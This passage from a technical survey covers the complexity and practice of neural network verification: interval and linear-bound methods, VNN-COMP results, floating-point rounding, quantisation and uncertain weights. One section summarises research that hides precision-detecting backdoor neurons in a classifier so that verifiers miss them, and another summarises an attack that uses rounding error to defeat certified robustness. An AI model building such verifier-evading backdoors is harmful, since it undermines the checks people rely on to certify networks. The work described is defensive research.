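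DeepGO was faster on a network with 1,000 neurons than on one with 500. A larger network makes each evaluation slower, roughly in proportion to its number of weights, but the number of evaluations depends only on the shape of the function, K, ε and the number of inputs. Size can still indirectly increase that number, because a valid K computed from the layers tends to grow with depth.

The number of inputs matters much more. In the experiments on handwritten digits, the seven networks had up to 19 layers and the images had 14 × 14 = 196 pixels, but each analysis let only eight of them change. With ε = 0.05 and K = 1, a grid needs 10 values per pixel, which gives 10⁸ evaluations for eight pixels and 10¹⁹⁶ for the whole image.

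### Intervals and δ-complete solvers

Solvers for formulas about real numbers can use the network's internal structure. They use interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. For the toy network on the unit cube, a single pass gives an output range from 1.076 to 2.924, the same as the calculation by hand. This proves, without any tolerance, that the output never reaches 2.93.

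Interval bounds are looser when terms depend on each other. For the constant function N(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) with x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two sigmoids as independent and gives the range 0.769 to 1.231 instead of the single value 1.

The branch-and-prune algorithm that Gao and colleagues analyse splits the input region until such bounds are good enough. It keeps a list of boxes, takes one out and repeatedly *prunes* it by removing parts that cannot contain a solution. For x = y² with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, it can remove every y above 2, because y² would be larger than 4 and x is at most 2. If nothing is left, the algorithm moves on to the next box. If the remaining box is narrower than a limit chosen from δ, it answers "δ-sat"; otherwise it splits the box in two. It answers "unsat" when the list is empty.

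With N(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) and t = 1.003, the result depends on δ:

- For δ = 0.01, the algorithm reaches a box of width 1/64, where the bounds still allow an output of 1.003 and differ by less than δ. It answers "δ-sat", which is correct because 1 lies in the grey zone.
- For δ = 0.001, it keeps splitting. At width 1/128, every upper bound is below 1.003, so it answers "unsat" after removing 128 boxes.

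Gao and colleagues claim that a suitable width limit exists for every δ if and only if pruning never enlarges a box, never removes a solution, and leaves only boxes whose interval bounds still allow a solution. These conditions are not quite sufficient, because they don't require the bounds to tighten as boxes shrink. Suppose the bounds for f(x) = x² + 1 were −10 and 10 on every box. Pruning could then leave all boxes unchanged, and the algorithm would return "δ-sat" for f = 0, although f is never below 1. Gallego-Hernández and colleagues add the missing requirement in their definition of an interval-computable function, whose bounds must become arbitrarily tight as the box shrinks.

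Networks meet this requirement because, on a box of width w, the interval bounds differ by at most K′w, where K′ is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A width limit just below δ/K′ is therefore small enough, and repeated halving produces at most about (2K′/δ)ⁿ final boxes. This number is again exponential in the number of inputs, though pruning often removes large boxes early. If the formula has a separate variable for every neuron, the solver may have to split those variables too.

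dReal, a solver built on these ideas, can answer only "unsat" or "δ-sat". Gallego-Hernández and colleagues compared it with their own 2026 solver, Yices-TRA, on 2,512 formulas with sine and exponential functions, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. Yices-TRA first replaces each of these functions by a new variable and solves the remaining polynomial problem exactly. It then checks the solution with interval arithmetic. If the check fails, it adds polynomial bounds on the function near that solution and tries again.

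| Solver (δ = 10⁻³) | sat | unsat | δ-sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yices-TRA | 101 | 954 | 230 |
| dReal | – | 643 | 558 |

Yices-TRA proved that 226 of dReal's 558 "δ-sat" formulas have no solution, so at least 40% of those answers were false alarms. Setting δ to 10⁻⁹ hardly changed dReal's results, perhaps because many of the formulas come extremely close to having a solution. Yices-TRA settled 17 of its own 230 "δ-sat" formulas by shrinking δ. The formulas come from a general benchmark, so the results don't show how either solver would perform on large networks.

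### Branch-and-bound with linear bounds

Linear bounds preserve dependencies between terms. In the example N(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x), σ(x) is concave for x between 0 and 1, so any tangent lies above it. σ(−x) is convex there, so the straight line between its end points lies above it. If we choose the tangent with the opposite slope to this line, the x terms cancel when we add the two bounds, leaving an upper bound of 1.0071, compared with 1.231 from interval arithmetic. Splitting the interval once reduces the bound to 1.0024, which proves that N never reaches 1.003. Interval arithmetic needed 128 boxes to prove this.

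The verifier α,β-CROWN applies the same idea to whole networks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. For a ReLU node whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, two lines enclose the activation:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

Substituting such lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the inputs that is never below N. Its maximum on a box is at a corner that is easy to find. The verifier uses gradient ascent to choose values of α that tighten the bounds.

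If the bound is still too high, the verifier splits the problem. It can divide the input box, or it can treat a ReLU node as active in one subproblem and inactive in the other, which makes the node linear in both. The β in the name refers to extra parameters that incorporate these conditions into the bounds. Once every undecided node has been split, only the linear programs of the exact method for ReLU networks remain, so the worst-case running time doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

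A tolerance can end the search earlier. Let B be the largest output found by running the network, and let U be the highest upper bound over all open subproblems, or B if that is higher. The true maximum M lies between B and U. Once U − B ≤ ε, there are only two cases:

- If U < t, no input reaches the threshold, and the answer is no.
- If U ≥ t, then B ≥ t − ε, and the answer is yes, with an input as evidence.

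If time runs out first, U − B still bounds the error. The tolerance is then computed rather than set in advance.

Sigmoid and tanh nodes never become linear, however often we split their input ranges. GenBaB, an extension of α,β-CROWN, applies branch-and-bound to these and other nonlinear functions. Halving a node's input range reduces the error of its linear bounds to about a quarter, so making this error a hundred times smaller takes about ten times as many pieces per node. With interval bounds, it takes about a hundred times as many. A positive ε lets the search end even when M equals t, provided that it keeps refining every node that affects the result.

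### Over-approximations without a stated error

Some methods push a whole set of inputs through the network. CORA and PyRAT use *zonotopes*, whose points are a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. NNV and nnenum use *star sets*, which restrict these multipliers by linear inequalities. At each nonlinear layer, these tools can enclose the true set in a slightly larger one that is easier to describe.

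The final set contains every possible output, so the network is safe if the set misses the dangerous region. If the two overlap, we can't tell whether the network is safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of outputs that the network can't produce. A single pass also doesn't show how much larger the set is than the true set of outputs. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such methods, which give only an "upper bound", from those with a "converging bound", such as DeepGO. The hardness results for relaxations imply that, unless P = NP, a fast single pass must sometimes be very loose.

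Most of these tools therefore repeat the pass on smaller pieces. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV first samples inputs to look for a violation, then tries coarse and finer over-approximations, and finally computes the exact set if possible. PyRAT always reaches an answer for ReLU networks given enough time.

### Results of the verification competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares such tools on hardware of equal cost. Apart from a small numerical allowance in one of the two scorings, the tools must answer the exact question, so an unsolved instance usually means that the tool ran out of time. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the seventh competition for July 2026 in Lisbon. In 2025, seven tools took part and α,β-CROWN won. It solved 95% of the instances in the main track (2,575 of 2,699), or 92% excluding the 1,080 instances that use small text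 classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. The last three rows come from the extended track, which had fewer participants.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Distorted digits, ReLU and sigmoid | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 of 72 |
| CORA, image classification | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |
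| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Power grids, sigmoid and trigonometric functions | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 63 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, image classification | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The original verification times for ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

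A network's number of parameters does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table had no unsolved instances, partly because some of them change only a single pixel, while the much smaller vision transformers had the lowest share of solved instances. These figures also depend on how the instances were chosen. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, and removed images that a simpler version of its method could verify. Even so, Manino, Farias and colleagues consider networks with more than a few million neurons a challenge for current verifiers in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

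One benchmark consists of 3-SAT formulas translated into ReLU networks with one hidden layer, much like the reductions that prove NP-hardness. It has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables each, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100. PyRAT found a solution for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved that only 9 of the other 50 were unsatisfiable. SobolBox, which mainly samples inputs, solved 10 formulas and gave 33 wrong answers. Random formulas of this size are easy for modern SAT solvers, so the perfect scores are consistent with an exponential worst case.

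## Rounding, quantisation and uncertain weights

Most verifiers analyse a network over the real numbers, but a deployed network usually computes in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits and double precision 53. Above 2²⁴, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Evaluating from left to right in single precision therefore gives 0 for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ but 1 for 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. Software libraries order additions to suit the hardware, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

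### Networks that are safe only over the real numbers

A small network shows how large the effect can be. For x between 1/2 and 1, let

h = ReLU(x + 2²⁴), g = ReLU(h − 2²⁴), N(x) = 1 − g.

Over the real numbers, N(x) = 1 − x, which is never above 1/2. In single precision, h rounds to 2²⁴ for every x, so g is 0 and the output is always 1. With the threshold t = 3/4, the network is safe by a margin of 1/4 in exact arithmetic, but every output it computes in single precision is above the threshold. This failure can't be predicted from the network's steepness, because every layer has Lipschitz constant 1.

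Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such failures in ordinary trained networks. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming. They dimmed an image that MIPVerify had certified as robust until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find a permitted alteration that left the correct label almost no margin, and changed the pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ until rounding errors made the network misclassify the image. Across 64 images and five implementations of the same network operations, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, 32 of them with the implementation that had the largest rounding errors. Since every image had been placed at the edge of what the verifier could certify, the rate for ordinary images is probably much lower.

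Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this isn't enough, because these verifiers still bound the real-valued output and not the output that a particular machine computes. To show this, they hid "detector" neurons in a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. One detector computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2²⁴ or 2⁵³, and so reveals the machine's precision. Another adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω, which gives 512 in this order but 0 if ω comes first, because every 1 is then lost to rounding. When a detector detects its target environment, it triggers a backdoor that reduces the accuracy to 0.11%.

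Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed both of these backdoors but found an easier one that also depends on the order of additions. The backdoor with 512 ones never activated in the eight environments they tried, but the precision backdoor worked. Because these networks are deliberately malicious, the results matter most to anyone who has to certify a network from an untrusted supplier.

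If the deployed machine always uses the same known precision and order of operations, interval arithmetic that matches both exactly gives correct bounds. If the order can vary, a verifier has to cover the worst order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

### When a tolerance absorbs rounding error

Let β be a bound on the difference between the computed and the real output anywhere on X. A "no" answer to approximate reachability guarantees only that M < t, so the computed output could still be as high as t + β. A positive ε doesn't help by itself because it adds no safety margin.

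We can create the margin by using part of ε. If β < ε, we ask the question with threshold t − β and tolerance ε − β. If the answer is no, then M < t − β, so every computed output is below t. If the answer is yes, we still know that M ≥ t − ε.

For the toy network on the unit cube, β is easy to estimate. In single precision, rounding a number of absolute value at most 1 adds an error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸:

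1. The three subtractions before the sigmoid add at most 3 × 2⁻²⁴.
2. The sigmoid divides this by at least 4. Suppose that the library's sigmoid routine adds an error of up to 4 × 2⁻²⁴.
3. Multiplying by 4 is exact but enlarges the error to at most 19 × 2⁻²⁴, which is less than 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

For t = 2.93 and ε = 0.001, we therefore use the threshold 2.9299988 and the tolerance 0.0009988. The largest real output is 2.9242, so the algorithm must answer no, and this answer also holds for the deployed network.

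Depth can make β too large. In the earlier example of twenty layers that each double distances, rounding errors of 2⁻²⁴ per layer can add up to about 0.06, which is within a tolerance of 0.1 but not 0.01. In double precision, the same calculation gives an error of about 10⁻¹⁰.

Cancellation is harder to notice. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) explains, for programs that run on graphics processors, that the rounding error of a sum grows with the absolute values of its terms, while the result may be close to 0. In the example with 2²⁴, a correct calculation gives β = 1, which is larger than the network's whole output range, so no useful ε can cover it. Jia and Rinard point out that a network can also multiply its scores by 10⁷. This multiplies the rounding errors too. So β has to be calculated for each network, because even a margin that looks generous may be too small.

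### Near misses in the verification competition

VNN-COMP faces the same problem when it checks counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues scored the seven 2025 tools in two ways, and NNV and nnenum swapped places between the rankings. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small amount. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers changed this rule because relaxing the conditions changes the question and can turn a safe instance into an unsafe one.

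Since 2026, the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and check the output:

- If the output meets its conditions exactly, the tool gets 10 points. Any tool that declared the instance safe is wrong and loses 150.
- If the output misses them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool also gets 10 points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that declared the instance safe.

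In the second case, the scoring has a band of width 10⁻⁴ in which two tools can give opposite answers and both get full points.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also has rounding errors, so the classification of a borderline counterexample can depend on the software version. A reference can even be less accurate than the program it checks. *Beyond atol and rtol* gives an example in a 16-bit format where the reference value was 24% off, while the tested program's value was almost exactly right.

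### Verifying the program instead of the function

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, using software verifiers that can analyse C programs under the exact rounding rules of floating point. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. One program contains the activation x/(|x| + 1), which is increasing over the real numbers but not in single precision, where its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

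With 15 minutes per program, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. CBMC had the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC had 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Its 2025 version solved 231 programs but gave ten wrong answers, and its 2026 version solved only 114, with none wrong. These tools can handle at most roughly a few hundred neurons, far fewer than α,β-CROWN can handle over the real numbers.

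The same study gives some evidence that rounding rarely matters in ordinary instances. Manino, Farias and their co-workers translated 208 unsafe instances from VNN-COMP into C and reran the known counterexamples. All but two instances still had at least one counterexample that worked.

### Quantised networks

Rounding errors would disappear if every intermediate result were exactly representable. Quantisation, which restricts weights and node values to a small set of numbers to save memory, can achieve this. Jia and Rinard suggest making all node values multiples of a step s₀ and all weights multiples of a step s₁. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the implementation's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple removes it.

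For example, if weights and node values are whole numbers between −127 and 127, each product is at most 16,129 in absolute value. The sum of a thousand products is then at most 16,129,000 in absolute value, which is less than 2²⁴, so single-precision arithmetic computes it exactly in any order.

Alsmann and colleagues show that the complexity of verifying a quantised network depends on two further choices. The first is the specification language. Linear specifications are lists of linear inequalities, while bit-vector specifications can refer to individual binary digits and combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The second is how the instance states the precision. The weights may already be in the final number format, or the instance may contain exact fractions and a separate instruction such as "use 1,000,000 bits", where the number takes only about twenty bits to write.

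| Weights and arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions, exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| Weights already in the final format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Separate precision, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate precision, floating-point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Separate precision, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

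In the second row, the certificate is an input, and we run the network on it with the prescribed rounding and check the specification. This also works for sigmoid networks if the format comes with a fixed, fast routine for the sigmoid. Exact verification of a deployed sigmoid network is therefore in NP, although nobody knows whether the same question over the real numbers is decidable. If the machine may add numbers in any order, the certificate can include the order.

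The hardness proof needs a small repair. Its gadget should output 0 only for inputs of 0 and 1, but the printed version also outputs 0 at 1/2, which allows the half-true inputs that broke the 2017 reduction. Wurm's counting network avoids this problem and needs only simple numbers such as 1/2, 1 and 2, and whole numbers up to the number of clauses.

Henzinger and colleagues proved PSPACE-hardness in a 2021 paper. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer attribute the hardness to the richer specification language, although many readers took the 2021 paper to mean that quantisation itself makes verification harder. The table shows that the hardness also depends on the separate precision, since verification with bit-vector specifications stays in NP when the weights are already in the final format. With a million-bit format, an input is far too long to serve as a certificate. But an algorithm can process fixed-point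 numbers digit by digit from the right and store only the carries, which takes polynomial memory. For general floating point, it may have to line up digits that are very far apart, and the exact complexity is open.

The NP result for linear specifications with separate precision assumes that quantising the weights takes polynomial time. Writing 1/3 to 2¹⁰⁰ binary places takes 2¹⁰⁰ digits, so the proof doesn't cover such cases unless the algorithm can store the rounded weights in a shorter form.

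### Random noise on the weights

Manufacturing variation in analog chips and memory faults can also make weights wrong. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that noise doesn't make verification easier in general, though it might have if hard instances depended on precisely matched weights. In the paper's setup, an adversary chooses a ReLU network, and every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, followed by rounding. Soltanalian considers whether a verifier that is always correct and always gives an answer can have polynomial *expected* running time for every original network.

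The proof starts from a network with one hidden layer and four ReLU nodes per clause. Its largest output is a third of the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. By Håstad's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas with m clauses from those in which at most 9m/10 can be true together. The largest output is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 3m/10 for the others. A threshold halfway between these two values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

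With σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), the noise changes the output by at most about 0.009m on average, roughly half of the margin. The probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). Somebody with a fast verifier could therefore translate a formula into a network, add the noise and run the verifier with a time limit to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. This would put NP inside BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most researchers consider that very unlikely.

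The margin has to grow with the size of the formula. If some assignment could satisfy all but one clause of an unsatisfiable formula, the margin would stay at 1/6, and the bound on the noise would exceed it at about twenty clauses. The argument also covers verifiers with a fixed output tolerance ε, because about half of m/60 usually remains after the noise, and this exceeds ε when m is large enough.

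Soltanalian's theorem is about the worst original network, so it doesn't predict how long verification takes for trained networks. It also leaves the input region and the threshold free of noise.

### Weights anywhere in a small box

Random noise changes the weights once, before verification begins. A certifier may instead want a guarantee for *every* combination of weights within the manufacturer's tolerances. Checking this means deciding whether some choice of weights, each from its own interval, and some allowed input meet a linear specification on the outputs. Wurm proves that this problem is ∃R-complete, even if every node computes the identity. With fixed weights, reachability for such networks is in P.

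A weight multiplies the value it acts on, so the result is linear in an unknown input when the weight is fixed, but is a product of two unknowns when the weight is unknown too. For example, suppose an input of 1 passes through two consecutive identity nodes, and both edges have the same unknown weight q between 1.4 and 1.5. The output is q², which equals 2 only when q = √2. Since √2 is irrational, no fraction can serve as an exact certificate that the output can be 2.

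The hardness proof encodes the problem with conditions of the form a + b = c and ab = 1. Each variable is the weight of an edge from an input fixed at 1. For a condition ab = 1, the value a passes through an edge with a new weight q. A second edge carries q directly to an output, so the specification can require q = b and aq = 1. Each condition a + b = c is a linear condition on the outputs.

The question remains ∃R-complete with narrower intervals, even if each weight in a network with P weights may deviate from its nominal value by at most 1/P¹⁰, or by at most 1/Pᵏ for any other fixed k. The proof needs some weights to act on two edges, as in convolutional layers, which use the same weights at many positions of an image. If every edge has its own independent weight, the exact complexity is open.

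Wurm concludes that the usual translation into mixed-integer linear programs can't handle uncertain weights unless ∃R = NP. But his specification requires exact equalities. If we allow a tolerance ε > 0 at the output, the problem is in NP again, and the proof is short. We treat the uncertain weights as additional inputs and guess a grid point for the weights and inputs together. Each layer multiplies values by weights but never multiplies two values together, so the Lipschitz constant still has only polynomially many bits. In the example, q = 1.414 gives 1.9994, which is close enough for ε = 0.001.

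The problem is still hard, however. In a network built from a graph, each vertex has an input between 0 and 1. For each edge, an identity node computes xᵢ − xⱼ, and an uncertain weight between −1 and 1 connects this node to the output. The best weight has the same sign as the difference, so the largest output is the maximum of the sum of all |xᵢ − xⱼ|. As Soltanalian notes for a similar ReLU network, this maximum is the optimum of MAXCUT for the graph, which is NP-hard to compute. Since the optimum is a whole number, the question stays NP-hard for every ε < 1, even though no weight acts on more than one edge. Narrowing the weight intervals only scales the output down, which a larger fixed weight at the end can reverse.

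The place of a tolerance therefore matters as much as its size. Shrinking the weight intervals leaves the problem ∃R-complete as long as their widths stay positive, while any positive tolerance at the output is enough to put it in NP:

| Where errors are allowed | Identity network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | in P | NP-complete |
| At the output | in P | NP-complete |
| In the weights, drawn at random before verification | in P | no expected polynomial time unless NP ⊆ BPP |
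| In the weights, anywhere in small intervals | ∃R-complete | ∃R-complete |
| In the weights and at the output | NP-complete | NP-complete |
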